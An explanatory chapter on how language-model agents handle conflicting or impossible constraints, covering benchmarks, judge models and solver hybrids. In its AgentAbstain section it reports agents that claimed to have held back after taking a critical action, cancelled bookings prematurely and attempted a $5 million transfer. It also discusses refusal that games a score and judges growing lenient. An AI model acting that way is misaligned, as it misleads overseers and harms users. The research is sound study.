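A checker could find the conflict between ALMI's smoke and fall rules because people had written both rules in a formal language. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a flight search or a payment service, and it gets its instructions as ordinary text. It reads them, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it writes a final reply.

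Suppose a user writes, "Cancel my flight tomorrow and book another one that gets in by noon, costs at most €200 and has a window seat." The agent finds three flights:

| Flight | Departs | Arrives | Price | Window seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8:30 | 10:30 | €260 | yes |
| B | 9:15 | 11:15 | €180 | no |
| C | 11:30 | 13:30 | €150 | yes |

Each flight meets two of the three requirements. A planner given these requirements as hard constraints would report that no plan exists. A language model has no separate reasoner to do this, so nothing guarantees that the agent will detect the conflict. It may tell the user about it, or it may book flight B without mentioning the seat.

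To handle a request with conflicting requirements well, an agent has to notice the conflict and work out which requirement matters least to the user. If the requirements come from different people, it also has to know whose to follow. Researchers tested these abilities separately in 2026.

### Noticing that a task can't be done

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by taking away tools. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four existing collections, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. A task that involves a payment, for example, becomes impossible without the payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible.

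The instructions required each agent to judge first whether it could do the task, and to stop if it couldn't. These are the results from May 2026, averaged over the four collections:

| Model | Impossible tasks on which it wrongly continued |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% |
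| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% |

An agent without a reminder to check would probably do worse. Continuing also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as stopping early.

Agents wrongly continued far less often when the work was split between two models. A planner first broke the task into steps and listed what each one required, and an executor then called the tools. The nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested alone wrongly continued on an average of about 49% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for the eight pairs. The pairs' rates ranged from 2.6% to 19.6%, and the planner in the best pair was Qwen3.5-122B, which had a rate of 57.8% by itself. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those figures are for one model and one pair.

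An agent that refused every task would score 0% on this measure, the best possible result. The main results for the pairs cover only impossible tasks, so some of the improvement could come from planners that stop too readily.

Another of the paper's findings is doubtful. Cheng and colleagues report that the models completed many impossible tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorised answers from public datasets. But for every model, the number of these successes equals the number of tasks on which it wrongly continued. That would mean the models never failed after wrongly continuing, yet the paper also reports the average cost of such failures.

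*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding constant refusal by testing agents on pairs of tasks. One version of each task is sound, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the faulty version, the file's own data list the 2024 version as approved, but an official register lists the 2025 version. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets 0%, and one that acts at random gets at most 25%.

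The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for 17 models: six GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and six open-weight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%.

Contradictory instructions were among the hardest cases. The average score was 67% when a necessary tool was missing and 33% when the request contained conflicting constraints. In that second category, the agents acted on 90% of the sound requests but refused or questioned only 41% of the contradictory ones. Cheng and colleagues tested only missing tools, so their results may overstate how well agents notice impossible tasks in general.

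Newer models didn't always do better on conflicting constraints. GPT-5 scored 43.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 18.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 68.6%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted every task once, so small differences between models are not reliable.

In a task much like the flight example, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs across the benchmark where agents should have abstained, they took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. They were also no more cautious when a mistake would change something, refusing about 63% of faulty tasks that involved an action and 62% of those that asked only for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in one faulty task, and the transfers failed only because the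 simulated account didn't contain enough money.

### Choosing what to give up

In its pairs, AgentAbstain counts refusing or asking as the right response to a conflict, so an agent that booked the aisle seat on flight B and explained why would fail. This rule makes sense for a cancellation, which the agent may not be able to undo. For a search, the agent can just as well show the closest match, because the user can still turn it down.

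*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests this second response with 122 requests for cars. Each request lists four basic features, such as the make, and two or four wishes about, for example, price, size or fuel consumption. No car in the database fully matches any of the requests. The agent has to ask about the wishes, drop the least important one and recommend a car.

To score this, the benchmark needs to know which wish is least important. An "oracle" settles that as follows:

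1. A program gives each additional wish a random weight and scales the weights to add up to 1. They might be 0.4 for price, 0.3 for year, 0.2 for fuel consumption and 0.1 for size.
2. The wish with the lowest weight is the one to drop, here size.
3. Among the cars that meet the remaining wishes, the program picks the one that best fits the weights.
4. GPT-5 writes a short description of a person with these priorities, without the numbers. In this example, the person might have a strict budget but be willing to get used to a bigger car.

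The agent never sees the weights and has to infer them from the conversation. Kurmaz tried three ways to infer them with Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The model rated each wish as soon as the user answered a question about it, rated all the wishes together at the end, or compared them two at a time. Two baselines ignored the user's priorities. The greedy baseline tried dropping each wish and chose the one whose removal left the fewest matching cars, as long as at least one car remained. The other used a solver-style check to find the conflict and restore a match.

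The clearest test is a group of about 40 requests with four additional wishes, where dropping any one of them makes a car available. The table shows how often each method dropped the right one:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each wish as it comes up | 55.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Rate all wishes at the end | 40.0% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Compare wishes in pairs | 12.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
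| Greedy | 12.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Solver-style repair | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only three of the fifteen scores are better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random. The solver-style method always found a car to recommend, but it almost never gave up what the user cared about least. Kurmaz explains that the smallest change to a request isn't necessarily the one that matters least to the user.

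Additional training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 44% to 52% with the first method and from 40% to 56% with the second. The test set had only about 25 requests, so these gains amount to two and four requests.

The oracle also limits what the scores mean, because random weights can be nearly equal. Nobody could tell from a short description that one wish has a weight of 0.20 and another 0.22, so an agent that drops the "wrong" one hasn't really misunderstood the user. The three models are also small, so the results don't show how well the leading models of early 2026 would have done.

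### Ranking instructions from many sources

A language-model agent may receive instructions from its developer, its user, a configuration file and another agent, all in the same text. Developers usually train models to rank instructions by a few fixed roles, for example putting the developer above the user. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a longer ranking given only in the prompt.

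Each instruction comes with a number, and if two conflict, the agent should follow the one with the lower number. This is an explicit form of *lex superior*, the maxim that favours the higher authority. If the numbers are equal, the agent should follow the later instruction, as under *lex posterior*. For example, if an instruction numbered 5 requires an indent of two spaces, one numbered 2 requires four spaces, and one numbered 9 requires tabs, the agent should use four spaces.

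The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the agent writes a short Python program under 12 style instructions. These instructions have up to 12 ranks, and about six of the instructions should take precedence. The other 426 tasks come from 46 real-world agents, and their instructions have up to seven ranks. An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should take precedence and, in the coding tasks, its program works.

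In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of thirteen models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.3%, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model 4.1%. The median among the ten models with detailed results was about 32%. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on tests with only two ranks.

An agent passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction, so these scores are lower than the rate at which the models follow single instructions. If an agent followed each of six winning instructions 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all six in only about 61% of tasks. GPT-5.4 scored close to that on the coding tasks at its highest reasoning setting (60.9%), compared with 15.5% when it didn't reason before answering. Some tasks may also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues estimate from their own checks that a perfect agent could score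 at least about 80%.

Longer rankings made the tasks harder. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions the same but went from six ranks without conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts, and scores dropped by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points. The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When the researchers changed the numbers slightly without changing their order, 8% to 17% of the results flipped between pass and fail for five of the six models they tested. Some of these flips may be normal variation between runs of the same model.

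The researchers worked out the correct answers with an ordinary program, which can compare two ranks without error and needs only a list of which instructions conflict. A developer with such a list could therefore remove the outranked instructions before the model reads the prompt. Without the list, the model has to find the conflicts in the text, a task that the norm-based agents left to unification and constraint solving.

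### When all the constraints can be met

Agents can break constraints even when all of them can be met. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) consists of 200 planning and scheduling problems in ten fields. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had found a solution to each one and proved it optimal. The models received each problem in plain English and had to answer without using a solver.

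| Model | Met every constraint | Within 0.1% of the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

The second column counts only answers that also met every constraint. Answers that met the constraints averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value, depending on the model. The difficulty was meeting all the constraints at once. When deciding which facilities to open and which customers each should serve, the models succeeded 85% of the time on average. When assigning hours to workers with different qualifications, they succeeded in 1 of 120 attempts.

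Such a low score might also mean that the English descriptions of those problems were unclear, since Gurobi worked from the formal version. Claude Opus 4.6's total counts 13 errors, such as unreadable answers, as failures.

When a language model fails to find a plan, these results also leave it unclear whether the problem is impossible or the model missed a solution. The Gurobi solver can determine which, and if a problem is impossible, it can identify a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold. Tso and colleagues used this to create the benchmark. Whenever a language model drafted an impossible problem, the solver returned the conflicting constraints and the model revised its draft.

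### One rule among fifty-seven

Developers also use language models as judges, to check whether another model's response breaks a rule. In December 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton University described a case in which a user asks whether it is safe to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. The model answers that it is generally safe and that the user should try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this response against a single rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the response against a longer list that included that rule.

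The experiments, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), used 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's specification for its models, 500 conversations and six judges. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Olmo-3-32B. Each one could answer yes (1), unsure (½) or no (0) to the question of whether a conversation broke a rule. A response that breaks any rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge's answers satisfy

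verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule.

The judges violated this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, verdicts on about two-thirds to four-fifths of the rules changed significantly when the other rules were present, and nearly always became more lenient. All six judges became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals that nobody gave the model.

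The judges assessed individual rules differently in the longer list. When they had to give a verdict on every rule in the same answer, their overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts, so the problem wasn't just that they combined them badly. Asking them to go through the rules one by one made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Liao and colleagues had more success with additional training and with rewriting the rules more clearly.

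The results don't show which verdicts are right. A judge that sees one rule at a time may be too strict. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses on each rule, and these errors were independent, 57 separate checks would flag about 68% of harmless responses. Some of the growth with the number of rules could come from such false alarms. Liao and colleagues also point out that courts interpret a provision in light of the text around it, though courts do so openly.

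In answer set programming, a plan that breaks a hard constraint is unacceptable however many unrelated constraints the program contains. When a designer gives a language model a list of rules, the other rules can weaken an absolute one even if they are never meant to override it, so the designer can't be sure the model will treat that rule as absolute.

### Adding a solver

Researchers can restore the missing guarantee by giving the reasoning back to a separate program. With the flight request, a hybrid of this kind would work as follows:

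1. The language model translates the request into constraints:

```
arrival:  arrives <= 12:00
price:    price <= 200
seat:     window = true
```

2. The solver tries to find a flight that meets all of them and proves that there isn't one.
3. It names the conflict, which here consists of all three constraints. This is a minimal unsolvable subset like those of the rover's goals.
4. The language model explains the conflict and suggests repairs: pay €260, take an aisle seat or arrive at 13:30.
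5. The user approves one, and the solver runs again with the changed constraint.

The agent should cancel the old flight only once the solver has found a replacement. If the program enforces this order, the agent can't leave the user without any flight, as one did in AgentAbstain.

Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built a planning assistant for a small modular factory in their laboratory. A database describes what each machine can do, for example that a drill can make holes from 5 to 10 mm deep. Its solver uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) to check combinations of logical conditions and arithmetic.

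The language model has less to translate here than in the flight example. It picks the goal in the database that matches the user's request, and the user confirms the choice. An ordinary program then turns the goal and the machine descriptions into constraints. If the solver finds no plan, GPT-4o analyses the conflict and proposes a change. The system changes the database only after the user approves. GPT-4o mini does the other language tasks.

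The researchers tested 23 cases in May 2026 and ran all but the ten questions about the machines five times:

| Type of case | Handled fully |
|---|---|
| Questions about the machines | 9 of 10 |
| Requests with a plan | 4 of 4 |
| Requests without a plan | 3 of 4 |
| Repairs followed by a new plan | 5 of 5 |

No plan could satisfy one request, which asked for a hole 2 mm deep and delivery to station 15. The drill can't make a hole that shallow, and the conveyor runs only from station 3 to station 7. The right repair was to change the depth to 5 mm and the destination to station 7. In two of five runs, the model instead proposed station 3, where the product already was. The solver accepted this and returned a plan that didn't move the product. The paper quotes this faulty repair as a representative example of the system's output.

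The same scenario needed two rounds of repair because the second conflict appeared only after the user had approved a fix for the first. This can happen whenever a solver reports one conflict at a time. A user may agree to give up one thing and then learn that it wasn't enough, whereas the rover's scientists could see all the conflicts before choosing.

The repair score of 5 out of 5 means only that the system made the approved change and then found a plan, so a plan that leaves the product at station 3 would also pass. Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested one factory and left a larger study with non-expert users to future work, so it is unclear whether users would notice a bad proposal before approving it.

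### What the solver can't check

If the solver returns a plan, the plan meets every constraint the solver received. If it reports that there is no plan, none exists under those constraints, and the ones it names really do conflict. These guarantees hold however badly the language model reasons. But they apply to the formal constraints, which may differ from what the user asked for:

| Mistake in translation | Solver's result | What happens |
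|---|---|---|
| The seat is missing | Flight B | The user gets an aisle seat without warning |
| "Gets in by noon" becomes "departs by noon" | Flight C | The user arrives at 13:30 |
| The price limit comes from an old request, and the user now wants only a window seat and arrival by noon | No flight | The user misses flight A, which would have been fine |

In the first two rows, the translation error hides a real conflict. AWARE-US happens to measure how often this occurs. None of its requests has a matching car, so if a system finds one without dropping a wish, it must have left out or misread something. The solver-style method did this at the following rates:

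| Model | Four wishes, only one repair works | Four wishes, any repair works | Two wishes, any repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |

In each of these runs, the system recommended a car that went against at least one of the user's wishes, after its own check had found no conflict. The figures leave out wrong translations that still matched no car, so the actual error rate could be higher. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, though GPT-4.1-mini also misread some questions in the conversational planning study.

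The greedy method's results are more evidence that translation was a problem. In the group where only one repair works, the method could have found the right wish by trial and error, without knowing the user's priorities, but it did so in only 43.9% of cases with Qwen3-8B and 7.3% with Llama-3-8B. Kurmaz also concludes that the main difficulty in this group comes before the repair, when the agent works out the constraints and their importance.

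People make translation errors too, as they did with the care robot's medicine rules. But a care robot's designers can review a fixed set of rules before anyone uses the robot, while a language model produces a new translation for every request. The solver also depends on the facts in its database. If a conveyor breaks and nobody records it, the solver will keep including that conveyor in plans.

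The system can ask the user to confirm the constraints before it acts. This works best if an ordinary program generates the wording directly from the formal constraints. If the language model paraphrases them, it may repeat what the user wrote and hide any mistake in the formal constraints. A user who reads "departs by 12:00, at most €200, window seat" has a good chance of spotting that the first item is wrong, but is less likely to notice that the seat is missing from a list of twenty requirements.
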